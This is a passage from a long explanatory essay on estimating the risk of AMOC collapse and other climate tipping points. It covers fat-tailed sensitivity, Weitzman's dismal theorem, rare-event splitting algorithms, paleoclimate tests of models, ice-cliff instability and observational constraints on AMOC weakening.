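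Later work mostly supports the critics. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from the climates of the distant past. Its 90% range for a closely related measure of sensitivity was 2.3 to 4.7 °C, compared with 2.1 to 8.8 °C from Roe and Baker's illustrative values. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a range of 2 to 5 °C. Past climates were especially useful for ruling out high values. If the sensitivity were 8 °C, the low carbon dioxide and large ice sheets of the last ice age should have made the Earth much colder than the geological evidence indicates. Some researchers still favour a higher value, including James Hansen and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for about 4.8 °C.

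The formula correctly described how a tail forms, but it was a poor guide to how long this one would last. The Atlantic's salt feedback amplifies uncertainty in a similar way while the circulation is stable. The closer the feedback comes to sustaining itself, the more a small error in its strength changes the predicted weakening. The formula no longer applies close to a tipping point, because it treats the feedback, f, as constant, whereas in Stommel's model the feedback changes as the flow slows.

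### Can the tail dominate the expected loss?

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If losses grow faster than probabilities shrink, most of the sum comes from the tail. This happens with Roe and Baker's formula, taken literally, because far into the tail the chance of exceeding a given warming falls only in inverse proportion to that warming. That corresponds to ξ = 1 in the generalised Pareto distribution, so even the average warming is infinite.

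The economist Martin Weitzman made a general version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have to estimate both the average and the spread of extreme warming from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes the tail fatter than a normal distribution's. Weitzman also assumed, as economists often do, that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. With a fat tail of possible ruin, this assumption made the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption infinite. A society that followed the calculation would give up almost everything it has to secure that unit.

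Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and did not recommend acting on it literally. An economist can avoid the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, but the recommended policy may then depend heavily on that limit, for which there is very little evidence. He concluded that cost-benefit studies that leave out the tail give a false impression of precision.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under very limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition particularly implausible because it implies that people would pay almost any price to remove a minute probability of ruin, which is not how they treat other small risks. Other critics added that societies can learn as the climate changes and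 correct course before the worst happens.

Nordhaus's objection is convincing against the claim of an infinite expected loss, but much less convincing against the weaker claim that a finite tail can matter a great deal. A 2% chance of losing half of the world's income adds as much to the expected loss as a certain loss of 1%, before any allowance for people's dislike of risk. His point about learning is also weaker for slow catastrophes, since an ocean can become committed to a change long before the damage is visible. The weaker claim still needs a credible estimate of the probability, because if the 2% should be 0.02%, that part of the expected loss is a hundred times smaller.

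### Steering a model towards collapse

Splitting algorithms, which date from the 1950s, break a rare event into a series of much more likely steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, the chance of throwing four sixes in a row is 1 in 1,296. Someone could estimate this by throwing four dice many thousands of times, or by throwing one die a few hundred times and raising the estimated chance of a six to the fourth power.

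Lestang and colleagues developed trajectory-adaptive multilevel splitting, a version for events that have to happen before a deadline. It works as follows when applied to the AMOC.

1. Run the model N times from its starting state to the deadline, with different random weather each time.
2. Score each run by how close it ever came to collapse. The simplest score is the share of its strength that the circulation lost.
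3. Discard the run with the lowest score.
4. Clone one of the other runs, picked at random, by copying its history up to the moment when it first beat the discarded run's score.
5. Rerun the model from that moment to the deadline with new random weather.
6. Score the runs again and repeat until all N of them have collapsed.

At no point does the algorithm push the simulated ocean. Every run follows the model's own equations from beginning to end, and the algorithm only selects which histories to continue. Each round removes the lowest-scoring 1/N of the runs, so about 1 − 1/N of the histories that had got that far go on to beat the discarded score. After K rounds, the estimated probability of collapse is

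p = (1 − 1/N)^K

With N = 100 and K = 700, p is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. All 100 final runs contain a collapse, although only about one in 1,100 ordinary runs would.

For the best possible score, the variance given by Esclapez and colleagues corresponds to a relative error of √(−ln p/N), or about 26% in this example. The algorithm has produced 100 complete runs and 700 reruns, most of which start partway through, so it has used at most as much computation as 800 complete runs. Plain sampling with 800 runs would have a relative error of about 120% and would produce no collapses about half the time. It would need about 16,000 runs to reduce the error to 26%.

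These are ideal figures because they assume the best possible score for each state of the ocean. That score is the probability that the state will lead to a collapse before the deadline, called the committor. Knowing the committor would make the algorithm unnecessary, because its value for the starting state is the probability the algorithm is supposed to find. In practice, researchers guess a score or use early runs to improve it. Jacques-Dumas and van Westen (2024), in *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm*, trained a machine-learning method on the algorithm's own runs to estimate the committor. This approach gave correct probabilities in a simple box model of the AMOC, but an ocean model has thousands of times as many variables.

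A poor score doesn't bias the estimate on average. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved this for a simplified version of the method, and later work extended the result. But individual estimates can still be badly wrong. Esclapez and colleagues tried several scores on a two-dimensional ocean model with about 10,000 variables, running the algorithm 100 times per score, with 25 model runs each time. The obvious score, the strength of the circulation, did worst. When the random disturbances were weak enough, all 100 attempts ended in extinction. This can happen because, after enough rounds of cloning, all 25 runs can descend from a single ancestor and share the same highest score. The algorithm then discards all of them, leaving nothing to clone, and the attempt counts as an estimate of zero.

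With somewhat stronger disturbances, the average of the estimates stayed close to zero for the first 60 attempts. Then a couple of attempts succeeded with very high estimates, and the average jumped. A team that ran only 20 attempts would have reported a probability that was far too low, with no sign of the error. The strength of the flow is probably a poor score because the distribution of salt matters too. A circulation that is weak for a year after a windy winter may be in less danger than a stronger one whose northern waters have become fresher.

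The best of the three scores came from the paths that earlier simulated collapses had followed. It avoided most of the failures but still fell well short of the ideal. When Esclapez and colleagues also added fresh water gradually, they calculated that plain sampling would give more precision for the same computing time at any probability above roughly 1 in 100,000. On that evidence, the twentyfold saving in the example above would disappear. But in *Comparing Rare-Event Algorithms and Direct Sampling*, Cini, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) used a different model with carbon dioxide held fixed and found that splitting gave the most precise estimates for a given amount of computing. The gain evidently depends on the model and the score, so researchers can't count on it in advance. Even when splitting is no more precise, it can provide more collapses to study. In the test by Esclapez and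 colleagues, it produced over a hundred times as many as plain sampling would have, so they could examine how a collapse begins.

### Applying the algorithms to the Atlantic

In 2019, Castellana and colleagues used splitting to make the first estimates of the chance that random variations in rain and evaporation would tip the AMOC. They represented the Atlantic as five boxes of water. Their main estimate was a 15% chance of a partial collapse within 100 years.

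The study defines a partial collapse as a temporary stop in North Atlantic sinking, and suggests that the dips in the measured AMOC may already include such events. The probability of a full transition to the off state within 100 years was below one in a billion for all the parameter values tested, and it became appreciable only over about 10,000 years. The model did not include global warming, so neither figure is a forecast for this century.

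The 15% also depends on two quantities that scientists know only roughly. One is the amount of fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which measurements put between −0.35 and −0.1 Sv. The minus sign means the AMOC carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, so the salt-advection feedback would reinforce a slowdown. The other is the size of the random variations in rain and evaporation, which Castellana and colleagues estimated from observations to be at least 10% of the average freshwater flux.

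The model gives the 15% chance when the transport is −0.2 Sv and the variations are 10%. At −0.1 Sv, the chance is negligible until the variations exceed 20%. A temporary halt becomes almost certain with a transport below −0.2 Sv and larger variations. Castellana and colleagues ran the algorithm 15 times for each of 12,500 combinations of the two quantities. The error bars on each probability were narrow, but they could not tell which combination describes the real Atlantic. Esclapez and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their larger model. Without any added fresh water, reducing the noise strength to a quarter lowered the probability of collapse from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100 million.

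The choice of model also matters. In the intermediate-complexity model that Cini and colleagues used for their present-day experiment, internal variability alone could cause a lasting collapse. In *Investigating the possibility of rare spontaneous AMOC transitions*, Wouters, Hu and colleagues (2026) are trying a similar cloning method in FAMOUS, a low-resolution model derived from a UK Met Office model. So far they have found no spontaneous collapse. FAMOUS may be more stable, or their algorithm may have missed collapses that the model can produce, because they selected runs by the strength of the AMOC, the score that failed so badly for Esclapez and colleagues. Wouters, Hu and colleagues are now looking for a better score.

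The estimates most relevant to policy come from Cini and colleagues, who added rising carbon dioxide. In *Sampling AMOC tipping events with a rare event algorithm* (Cini, 2026), the team ran ensembles of 256 members in a coarse climate model called PlaSim-LSG. They counted a run as successful if the AMOC fell below 9.4 Sv, a much weaker condition than the 3 to 6 Sv that many modellers require for a collapse. An earlier account of the project, *Assessing the Probability of CO2-Driven AMOC Collapses Using Rare Event Algorithms* (Cini, Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra, 2025), associates the target state with a temperature change of 1 °C over central and western Europe. That change would be seriously disruptive, but far milder than the winters that follow a full collapse in other models.

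The team first held carbon dioxide constant at 500 or 600 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. The probability of reaching the weak state within 150 years was between 1% and 7.5%. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the average wait would be between 1,900 and 15,000 years. Under very high emissions, the risk rises steeply, to 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200, but it stays substantially lower under the two scenarios with lower emissions. Splitting is most useful for estimating the risk by 2100, since a few dozen ordinary runs would be enough to detect the larger risks by 2150 and 2200.

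All these figures leave out meltwater from Greenland, which PlaSim-LSG does not simulate. Cini expects that including it would raise the probabilities, because the extra fresh water tends to weaken the AMOC. Changing the score function or adding more clones cannot show by how much, because every cloned run comes from the same model and so also lacks the meltwater.

A comparison with the CMIP6 models suggests how large such structural errors might be. Under the same very high emissions, 57% of the models that Drijfhout and colleagues checked without extended runs had an AMOC below 10 Sv by 2100. In PlaSim-LSG, the chance of falling below 9.4 Sv by then is under 1%. The thresholds differ slightly, and differences in the models' initial AMOC strength could explain part of the gap. But a more than fiftyfold difference is far too large to be sampling error, and further runs of PlaSim-LSG would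 only give a more precise estimate of that model's own probability. The results are closer for the following century, when severe weakening becomes likely in both PlaSim-LSG and the CMIP6 models. This is less reassuring because the CMIP6 models generally leave out Greenland's meltwater too.

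## What can past events confirm about the models?

Earth's history might show whether PlaSim-LSG or the CMIP6 models are closer to the real Atlantic, because oceans and ice sheets have changed abruptly before. To test a model against a past event, researchers reconstruct the conditions that led up to the event, run the model under them, and compare the result with evidence of what happened.

Testing a model against a past event is more informative when a good model is much more likely than a bad one to reproduce it. Suppose a model with a realistic threshold has an 80% chance of reproducing the event, and a model with a badly wrong threshold has a 20% chance. A success then multiplies the odds that the model is realistic by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so someone who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. But if the modellers adjusted the inputs until the event appeared, the bad model would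 succeed almost as often as the good one. The ratio would then be close to 1, and a success should barely change anyone's confidence in the model.

Errors in the reconstruction weaken the test in a similar way. If they cut the good model's chance of success to 30%, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and a failure by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.9.

A model can also pass a fair test that has little relevance to the future, because the past event had a different cause, unfolded at a different rate or began in a different climate. The ice-age shutdowns of the Atlantic circulation have nearly all of these problems.

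### Are the models too stable?

In *Built for stability*, Valdes (2011) argued that no one had shown that the complex models behind the IPCC's reports could simulate an abrupt change. In two of his four well-documented examples, the models could not even reproduce the climate before the change. About 55.8 million years ago, a burst of warming raised temperatures by 5 °C in the tropics and by up to 20 °C at high latitudes, but the models made high latitudes far too cold even before the warming. Vegetation grew across much of what is now the Sahara until about 5,500 years ago, when the region dried out within decades to centuries. The models did not produce the full extent of the vegetation, so they could not simulate its loss.

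The other two examples involve the Atlantic. The overturning circulation is thought to have collapsed during six iceberg episodes, known as Heinrich events, in the last 120,000 years. In the classic simulation, modellers add about 1 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic and the circulation stops, but estimates of the real flow are only 0.1 or 0.2 Sv. Flows that small generally weaken the simulated circulation by about 30% and change Greenland's air temperature by only 2–3 °C, while the records show regional changes of up to 10 °C. The ice age also had about 25 episodes of rapid warming. To simulate the last of them, about 14,700 years ago, modellers had to add meltwater for many thousands of years longer than the evidence suggests.

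Valdes concluded that the models seem too stable and may give "a false sense of security" about the coming century. The two examples from warmer climates support this conclusion only weakly, because a model that starts in the wrong climate never reaches the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the Atlantic examples, which depend on estimates of how much fresh water entered the ocean, where and for how long. Valdes acknowledged that the Heinrich results could mean either that the complex models are much less sensitive than the real climate or that nobody has tested them properly.

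Five years earlier, Pitman and Stouffer (2006), in *Abrupt change in climate and climate models*, were more hopeful. They were encouraged by how well models captured the processes by which changes in ocean circulation cause abrupt changes elsewhere. The two assessments are compatible, because a model might correctly simulate how Europe cools after the circulation fails and still be wrong about what makes it fail.

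### Evidence from the seafloor

Researchers infer the strength of ancient currents from the chemistry of old mud, shells and corals. Hines, Foukal and colleagues review this evidence for the end of the last ice age in *Is There Robust Evidence for Freshwater-Driven AMOC Changes*. One of the most cited records uses protactinium and thorium, which form in a roughly fixed proportion as uranium decays in seawater. Thorium sticks readily to sinking particles and soon reaches the seabed, while protactinium stays in the water longer, so a strong current carries more of it away. A high ratio of protactinium to thorium in the mud therefore suggests a weak current.

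At the Bermuda Rise, in the northwest Atlantic, this ratio was high during Heinrich Stadial 1, a cold period from about 18,000 to 14,700 years ago. It was close to the proportion in which uranium produces the two elements, as would be expected if very little water was flowing out of the North Atlantic.

The ratio also depends on what the sinking particles are made of, so it isn't conclusive by itself. Records based on carbon and neodymium have different weaknesses, but many of them change at about the same times. Hines and colleagues consider an abrupt weakening of the circulation the simplest explanation for all of them. But none of these records can give the flow in sverdrups, so it is hard to tell a very weak circulation from one that stopped. The neodymium data give less support to a full collapse, and some sediment cores contain traces of deep water from the North Atlantic. The weak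 phase may not have been continuous either. Ocean News' *Sediment Core Data Shows AMOC Dynamics During Heinrich Event* describes 2026 research that found the circulation strengthened for centuries at a time during this phase.

Some models reproduce the weakening, but in two simulations that Hines and colleagues discuss, the modellers adjusted the supply of meltwater until the results matched the Bermuda Rise record and Greenland's temperatures. The simulations also match other climate records, which counts in their favour. However, they need about 0.2 Sv of fresh water during Heinrich Stadial 1, nearly twice as much as ice-sheet reconstructions provide, and they need it at the wrong times. When other modellers used more realistic amounts and dates, the circulation either survived or collapsed about 14,700 years ago, just when the real one seems to have recovered. Researchers call this mismatch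 the meltwater paradox.

The paradox weakens Valdes's argument that the models are too stable, but it doesn't show that they are right. If meltwater running off the ice sheets did not cause the shutdowns, the amount needed to stop a simulated circulation is a poor measure of whether the model is too stable. But then something else caused them, and the models may simulate it badly or not at all. Icebergs are one possible cause, because they carry fresh water much farther from the coast before they melt. By one recent estimate, icebergs released fresh water during Heinrich Stadial 1 at a rate comparable to Greenland's ice loss today, though nobody knows how long such a flow must last to disturb the circulation. In other simulations, gradual changes in carbon dioxide or in the height of the ice sheets, which redirects the winds, were enough to cause abrupt shifts.

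Several modelling studies also found the circulation less stable in intermediate climates than in either a full ice age or a warm period like the present. Christo Buizert, a palaeoclimatologist quoted in ECO Magazine's *AMOC Weakening Could Accelerate Planetary Warming Study Finds*, said his team's research suggests that the AMOC is more stable in a warmer world, but that the question needs more study. If this is right, an ice-age collapse is weaker evidence for a collapse today than it first appears.

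The mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, is a closer match for the coming century. It was roughly 3 °C warmer, with about 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide. But few sediment records that old are detailed enough to show whether the circulation changed abruptly.

Researchers have also tested models on the circulation at the height of the last ice age, when it kept running. *AMOC Behavior During the Last Ice Age Supports Warnings of Future Weakening* (2026), a summary from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, claims that today's models predicted this accurately. The palaeoceanographer Jean Lynch-Stieglitz was more cautious. She said in van Deelen's *The AMOC of the ice age was warmer than once thought* (2026) that scientists would have much more confidence in the models' projections if the models could simulate the ice-age circulation very well. Even then, the collapse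 threshold would remain untested, because the circulation didn't collapse during that period.

### The twentieth century as a test

Testing models against the twentieth century avoids some of the problems with the ice age, because the climate was close to today's and greenhouse gases were already rising. But the AMOC changed much less, and nobody measured it continuously. *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models* (McCarthy and Caesar, 2023) compared the available estimates with 135 runs from CMIP6 and 146 from the previous round, CMIP5.

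Two estimates based on observations show the AMOC weakening by nearly 1 Sv per decade from 1957 to 1992, while the models on average show it strengthening slightly. From 1993 to 2004, observations suggest that it strengthened by about 0.5 Sv per decade, while the models on average show it weakening slightly. The newer CMIP6 models tend to do worse than the CMIP5 models. Over the whole century, the AMOC weakens by 0.04 Sv per decade in the average CMIP5 run and strengthens by 0.07 Sv per decade in the average CMIP6 run.

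One explanation McCarthy and Caesar consider is that the models may be wrong, for example because they exaggerate the effect of air pollution on the AMOC or omit Greenland's meltwater. Another is that the observations may be wrong. The estimate for 1957 to 1992 from direct measurements depends on ship crossings in just three years, when the circulation could easily have been in unusual states. Many longer reconstructions infer the flow from sea surface temperature, using an assumed link that often comes from models.

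It may also be wrong to expect the average of many runs to match the real ocean's history, because averaging cancels the chance variations that any single history includes. A fairer test is whether the real history lies within the spread of the individual runs, and it barely does. From 1950 to 1985, the CMIP6 runs had a mean trend of +0.27 Sv per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A real trend of −1 Sv per decade would be about three standard deviations below that mean, though the periods do not match exactly.

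Some forecasting systems start their models from the measured state of the ocean. In hindcasts (runs over a past period that are compared with what happened), these systems show the AMOC weakening in the 1960s and strengthening in the 1990s, much as the observations suggest. This suggests large natural swings that ordinary climate runs could not be expected to reproduce on the right dates.

McCarthy and Caesar argue that low confidence about the past should mean lower confidence about the future. The IPCC had low confidence that the AMOC declined in the twentieth century, but it called a decline in the twenty-first "very likely" and had medium confidence that there would be no collapse. These judgments can be consistent, because strong warming could produce a trend large enough to stand out from swings that hid a weaker one. But this reasoning supports the predicted decline better than the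 absence of a collapse. If the real swings are larger than the simulated ones, random variation is more likely to push the circulation over a threshold than it is in the models. The rare-event studies found that the probability of collapse depends very strongly on the size of such disturbances.

### What 61 experts could agree on

In early June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries held a three-day workshop on these disputes. They included oceanographers, climate modellers, dynamical systems researchers and specialists in past climates. After preparatory webinars, they discussed definitions and then whether the Atlantic circulation can collapse, whether it has done so before, whether it is changing now and whether it will collapse in future. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) compiled the results in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, using notes, recordings and a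 survey held immediately after the workshop. They invited all participants to comment on the report, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

The participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms, but significant questions remain about how fast. They also agreed that the evidence for a total collapse in the past is weaker than scientists once thought, both for Heinrich Stadial 1 and for the Younger Dryas, a cold period that ended about 11,600 years ago. The strength and structure of the circulation almost certainly changed in both periods.

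If the ancient circulation weakened but did not collapse, a model that shows the same response to a realistic amount of meltwater is less obviously too stable. The model would still have to reproduce the severe cooling in the north. Modellers would also lose what had seemed to be their clearest real example of a complete collapse.

The participants disagreed most about whether the AMOC has already weakened since about 1850. Much of the dispute concerns a patch of the North Atlantic that has not warmed with the rest of the ocean. Some researchers treat it as a sign of a weaker AMOC, and others think that winds, clouds or air pollution make it hard to interpret. Participants also disagreed about whether realistic warming can tip the circulation. They considered it plausible that the AMOC has more than one stable state, but not everyone accepted that human influence is likely to move it from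 one to another.

MacGilchrist and colleagues also warn against relying on hosing experiments, in which modellers add fresh water to the ocean. The amounts are often unrealistic compared with how fast Greenland can melt, and the water enters in unrealistic places. More importantly, warming can slow the AMOC even if no extra fresh water arrives, because surface water in the far north loses less heat to warmer air, stays lighter and sinks less readily. The researchers recommend looking for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide instead, in models that can represent both warming and freshening.

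This advice limits what the ice-age tests can show. A model that reproduced the Heinrich events perfectly would have passed a test of its response to fresh water and possibly to ice-age winds, but it could still simulate the ocean's response to warming air incorrectly. The advice also makes some of the modelling evidence less relevant than it looked. The slow hosing experiments that found two stable states in all eleven models support Stommel's basic idea, but they are a poor guide to how much warming would cause a collapse. This criticism applies less to the surveys by Baker and colleagues and by Drijfhout and colleagues, because most of their runs raised carbon dioxide.

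### Ice cliffs and ancient sea levels

Researchers forecasting Antarctic ice loss have used the past more directly. Ancient sea levels helped them choose which model runs to believe. Their forecasts depend on marine ice cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back many of Antarctica's glaciers, and if warming destroyed a shelf, it could expose an ice cliff 100 metres or more above the water, too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would collapse and might leave another tall cliff behind it, so the retreat could continue without further warming.

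Nobody has observed this runaway retreat. *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (Edwards, Brandon and colleagues, 2019) describes the observational evidence for it as indirect: no ice cliffs taller than about 100 metres exist today, and the fronts of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one in Antarctica, have retreated rapidly.

In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the collapse of ice cliffs to a model of the Antarctic ice sheet. They ran 64 versions that differed in how readily the ocean melted the ice, how easily the ice shelves broke up and how fast the cliffs could collapse. They kept only the versions that matched estimates of Antarctica's contribution to sea level in two warm periods, one about three million years ago and the other between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. Under some of their assumptions, Antarctica would add more than a metre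 to sea level by 2100 if emissions were very high.

The forecast depended heavily on the sea-level estimate for the older period, three million years ago. DeConto and Pollard tried two ranges, 5–15 metres and 10–20 metres. None of their runs exceeded 12.4 metres, so the higher range kept only the model versions that lost the most ice. Choosing it raised the forecast for 2100 by as much as 40 centimetres, which could change the planned height of a coastal defence.

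Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the model with an emulator, a statistical approximation that predicts the full model's output for any parameter values. This let them examine far more versions than the original 64, including some without cliff collapse. They also added satellite measurements from 1992 to 2017 as a third test and allowed for errors in the model itself. With cliff collapse, the most likely contribution by 2100 under very high emissions was 45 centimetres, and the chance of more than a metre was 36%. An earlier analysis had put that chance at 65% by assuming the results followed a bell curve, but the distribution was lopsided, with most of the probability at lower values. Without cliff collapse, there was a 95% chance that the contribution would be below 43 centimetres.

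The past gave almost no basis for choosing between models with and without cliff collapse. Of the versions with it, 55% passed all three tests, compared with 51% of those without it. This multiplies the odds in favour of cliff collapse by 55/51, or about 1.08, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 52%. Once Edwards and colleagues had allowed for model error, the oldest period ruled out no versions. They concluded that the tests could neither confirm cliff collapse nor rule it out.

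Because the geological record was inconclusive, researchers turned to the mechanics of ice. *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves* (2019) modelled how an ice cliff behaves after it loses the support of its shelf. If the shelf disappears very quickly, the ice is brittle and even a fairly low cliff can break, though a 90-metre cliff would fail only if the shelf vanished in under an hour. If the shelf takes more than a few days to disappear, the ice has time to flow and relieve the stress, and a cliff can reach about 540 metres before it fails. Including this effect in ice-sheet models should reduce the predicted ice loss.

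DeConto and colleagues returned to the subject in 2021, but how fast and how far cliffs would collapse remained uncertain. ICCI's *With Taller Cliffs, Marine Ice Cliff Instability Accelerates Ice Loss from Antarctica* (2021) described another modelling study, in which cliffs at least 135 metres above the water could speed up the retreat. Together, these results make rapid retreat look less inevitable than it did in 2016, but they don't rule it out. Whether it happens depends on how fast ice shelves break up and how tall the exposed cliffs are, and we can learn little about either from ancient sea levels.

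### Why a good record on warming is not enough

Climate models have done better on changes that build up smoothly. McCarthy and Caesar give two examples. Around 2013, observational estimates of ocean warming were consistently lower than the models', and those of sea-level rise between 1902 and 1990 were higher. Researchers later corrected for known errors in a type of temperature probe and improved their methods for reconstructing past sea levels. Both revised estimates now fall within the range of the CMIP5 models.

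These comparisons with the past are weaker evidence than forecasts would be. But modellers built the CMIP5 models before the corrections, so nobody could have tuned those models to the revised numbers. McCarthy and Caesar hope that better measurements will resolve the AMOC dispute in the same way, but they acknowledge that the analogy doesn't prove this will happen.

Success of this kind is good evidence about how much heat the oceans take up, but it doesn't show that the models are right about thresholds. Pitman and Stouffer point out that a gradual change in what drives the climate can produce very different responses, including a shift to another state if more than one is stable. Models that agree closely about the gradual part can still differ completely on where the threshold is.

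Suppose that the AMOC weakens with warming T according to

weakening = a × [1 − √(1 − T/T_c)]

where T_c is the warming at which the circulation collapses and a is the weakening just before it does. As in Stommel's model, the flow falls more and more steeply as the threshold approaches. Two invented models might have these values:

| Warming | Weakening in model A (a = 8 Sv, T_c = 4 °C) | Weakening in model B (a = 16 Sv, T_c = 8 °C) |
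|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.07 Sv | 1.03 Sv |
| 2 °C | 2.3 Sv | 2.1 Sv |
| 3 °C | 4.0 Sv | 3.4 Sv |
| 4 °C | Collapse | 4.7 Sv |

At 1 °C of warming, the models differ by 0.04 Sv, far too little to detect among the ocean's natural swings. A century of accurate measurements could confirm both models equally well. Even at 3 °C they differ by only about 0.6 Sv, and the circulation in model A is then just one degree of warming from collapse.

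## Can present observations show which models to trust?

A record of past weakening could not distinguish model A from model B, but real models also differ in the strength of their present-day Atlantic circulation and in how salty and stratified (layered by density) their Atlantic is. If these differences correlate with how much the circulation later weakens, measurements of today's ocean could indicate which projections are more credible. Climate scientists call this approach an observational constraint, or an emergent constraint.

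### A worked example with five models

Suppose that five invented models simulate the following values.

| Model | AMOC strength today | Weakening by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 Sv | 4 Sv |
| 2 | 15 Sv | 4 Sv |
| 3 | 18 Sv | 9 Sv |
| 4 | 21 Sv | 10 Sv |
| 5 | 24 Sv | 13 Sv |

Without a constraint, a researcher would report the mean and standard deviation of the last column, 8 ± 3.9 Sv. Applying a constraint takes four more steps.

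1. Plot each model as a point, with today's strength on the horizontal axis and the weakening on the vertical axis.
2. Fit a line through the points. Here the best fit is weakening = 8 + 0.8 × (strength − 18).
3. Insert the real measurement. If instruments give a strength of 16 Sv, the line gives a weakening of 6.4 Sv.
4. Carry the errors through. The models scatter around the line, and five points fix its position only roughly, which together give an error of about 1.35 Sv. If the measurement has an error of 1 Sv, the slope turns it into 0.8 Sv of weakening. The total is √(1.35² + 0.8²), or about 1.6 Sv.

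The constrained estimate is 6.4 ± 1.6 Sv. It is lower than the models' average because the measured circulation is weaker than in the models, and its range is narrower because today's strength accounts for most of the differences between these models. The calculation assumes that the real Atlantic lies about as close to the line as the models do, which none of the four steps tests.

### From 32% to 51%

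In April 2026, Valentin Portmann of the University of Bordeaux and three co-authors published a constraint on future AMOC weakening in *Science Advances*. Under a middle emissions scenario, the CMIP6 models project a weakening of 32 ± 37% by the end of the century, a 90% range that runs from a slight strengthening to a loss of more than two thirds. Portmann's team narrowed this to 51 ± 8%, according to *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* on climatetippingpoints.info. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the percentages compare 2091–2100 with 1850–1900.

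The team had presented an earlier version with 30 models two years before, in Portmann, Swingedouw and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of different observational constraint methods to reduce the uncertainty*. The models' average flow at 26°N falls from 18.1 Sv to 11.6 Sv in that version, but individual models end the century between 4.3 and 21.3 Sv.

Most earlier constraints on the AMOC used a single measurement, usually its present strength. *Future changes in the AMOC* (Portmann, Swingedouw and Chavent, 2025) compared that approach with one that adds surface temperature and salinity from nine ocean zones. It also compared four statistical methods. A weighted average gives more weight to models that resemble the observations. Linear regression works as in the example above, with one or more measurements. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the models into groups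 by their present-day values. Ridge regression, which is rarely used in climate science, is a form of linear regression designed for many overlapping predictors.

With about 30 models and ten or more predictors, ordinary regression can fit the accidents of individual models. Ridge regression discourages this by choosing the coefficients bⱼ that minimise

Σ(projectionᵢ − fitted valueᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

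The first sum measures how badly the fit misses the models' projections, and the second penalises large coefficients, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neighbouring zones have identical salinity in every model and their coefficients need to add up to 1. Coefficients of 10 and −9 fit the models as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but with the first pair a tiny measurement error in one zone would cause a large error in the forecast. The penalty is 181λ for the first pair and 0.5λ for the second, so ridge regression gives the second.

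To choose between the methods, the team used a leave-one-out test. They removed one model, treated its present-day values as if they were observations of the real ocean, predicted its future from the remaining models, and compared the prediction with that model's own projection. They repeated this for each model. In the five-model example, the line refitted without model 1 predicts a weakening of 2 Sv for that model, which itself projects 4 Sv. Over all five models, the typical error is 1.5 Sv, compared with 4.4 Sv from guessing the average of the other four.

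Ridge regression with many predictors had the smallest leave-one-out error. Didier Swingedouw, one of Portmann's co-authors, said in a European Geosciences Union interview, *Observational constraints help narrowing down uncertainty on the future of the AMOC* (2026), that the machine-learning methods were too unstable with so few models. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reported that ridge regression cut the prediction error by 79%. That figure almost exactly matches the narrowing of the range from ±37 to ±8, and it can't measure how well the method predicts the real ocean, because nobody has observed the ocean's future.

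In a linear method such as this one, it is possible to see where the correction comes from:

constrained estimate = model average + Σ bⱼ × (observed valueⱼ − model averageⱼ)

Each term is a coefficient multiplied by the models' average error in one predictor. The surface salinity of the South Atlantic contributed the most. According to BBC Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster*, many models make the South Atlantic too fresh and the North Atlantic too cold. Models with a saltier South Atlantic tend to project a weaker AMOC, so correcting the salinity increases the projected weakening. Portmann and colleagues suggested that this may be because the salinity error distorts the salt-advection feedback at the southern edge of the Atlantic and makes some models too stable.

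The team's estimate has fallen slightly with each version, from 56% in 2024 to 54 ± 8% in 2025 and 51 ± 8% in the published paper. Swingedouw told EGU that the choice of zones is partly subjective and that the team may have underestimated the errors in the observations. The team is now working on both problems.

### A smaller decline from the same archive

A year earlier, Bonan, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the 18 CMIP6 models they used, the AMOC weakens by 8 ± 3 Sv between 1981–2010 and 2071–2100, and models with a stronger circulation today weaken more. Researchers had known about this pattern for years without a good explanation for it. Bonan and colleagues explained it with a standard approximation for the strength ψ of the overturning:

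ψ = g/(2ρ₀f₀) × Δρ × H²

Δρ is the density difference between the northern and the low-latitude Atlantic, and H is the depth of the overturning. The other symbols are constants for gravity, the density of seawater and the Earth's rotation. Because H is squared, a circulation that becomes 10% shallower also weakens by 19%.

In models with a strong AMOC, the North Atlantic is less stratified, so warming and fresh water at the surface mix deeper. The deep water becomes lighter, H shrinks more, and the circulation weakens more. Changes in H account for 61% to 74% of the variance in weakening across the models, depending on the emissions scenario.

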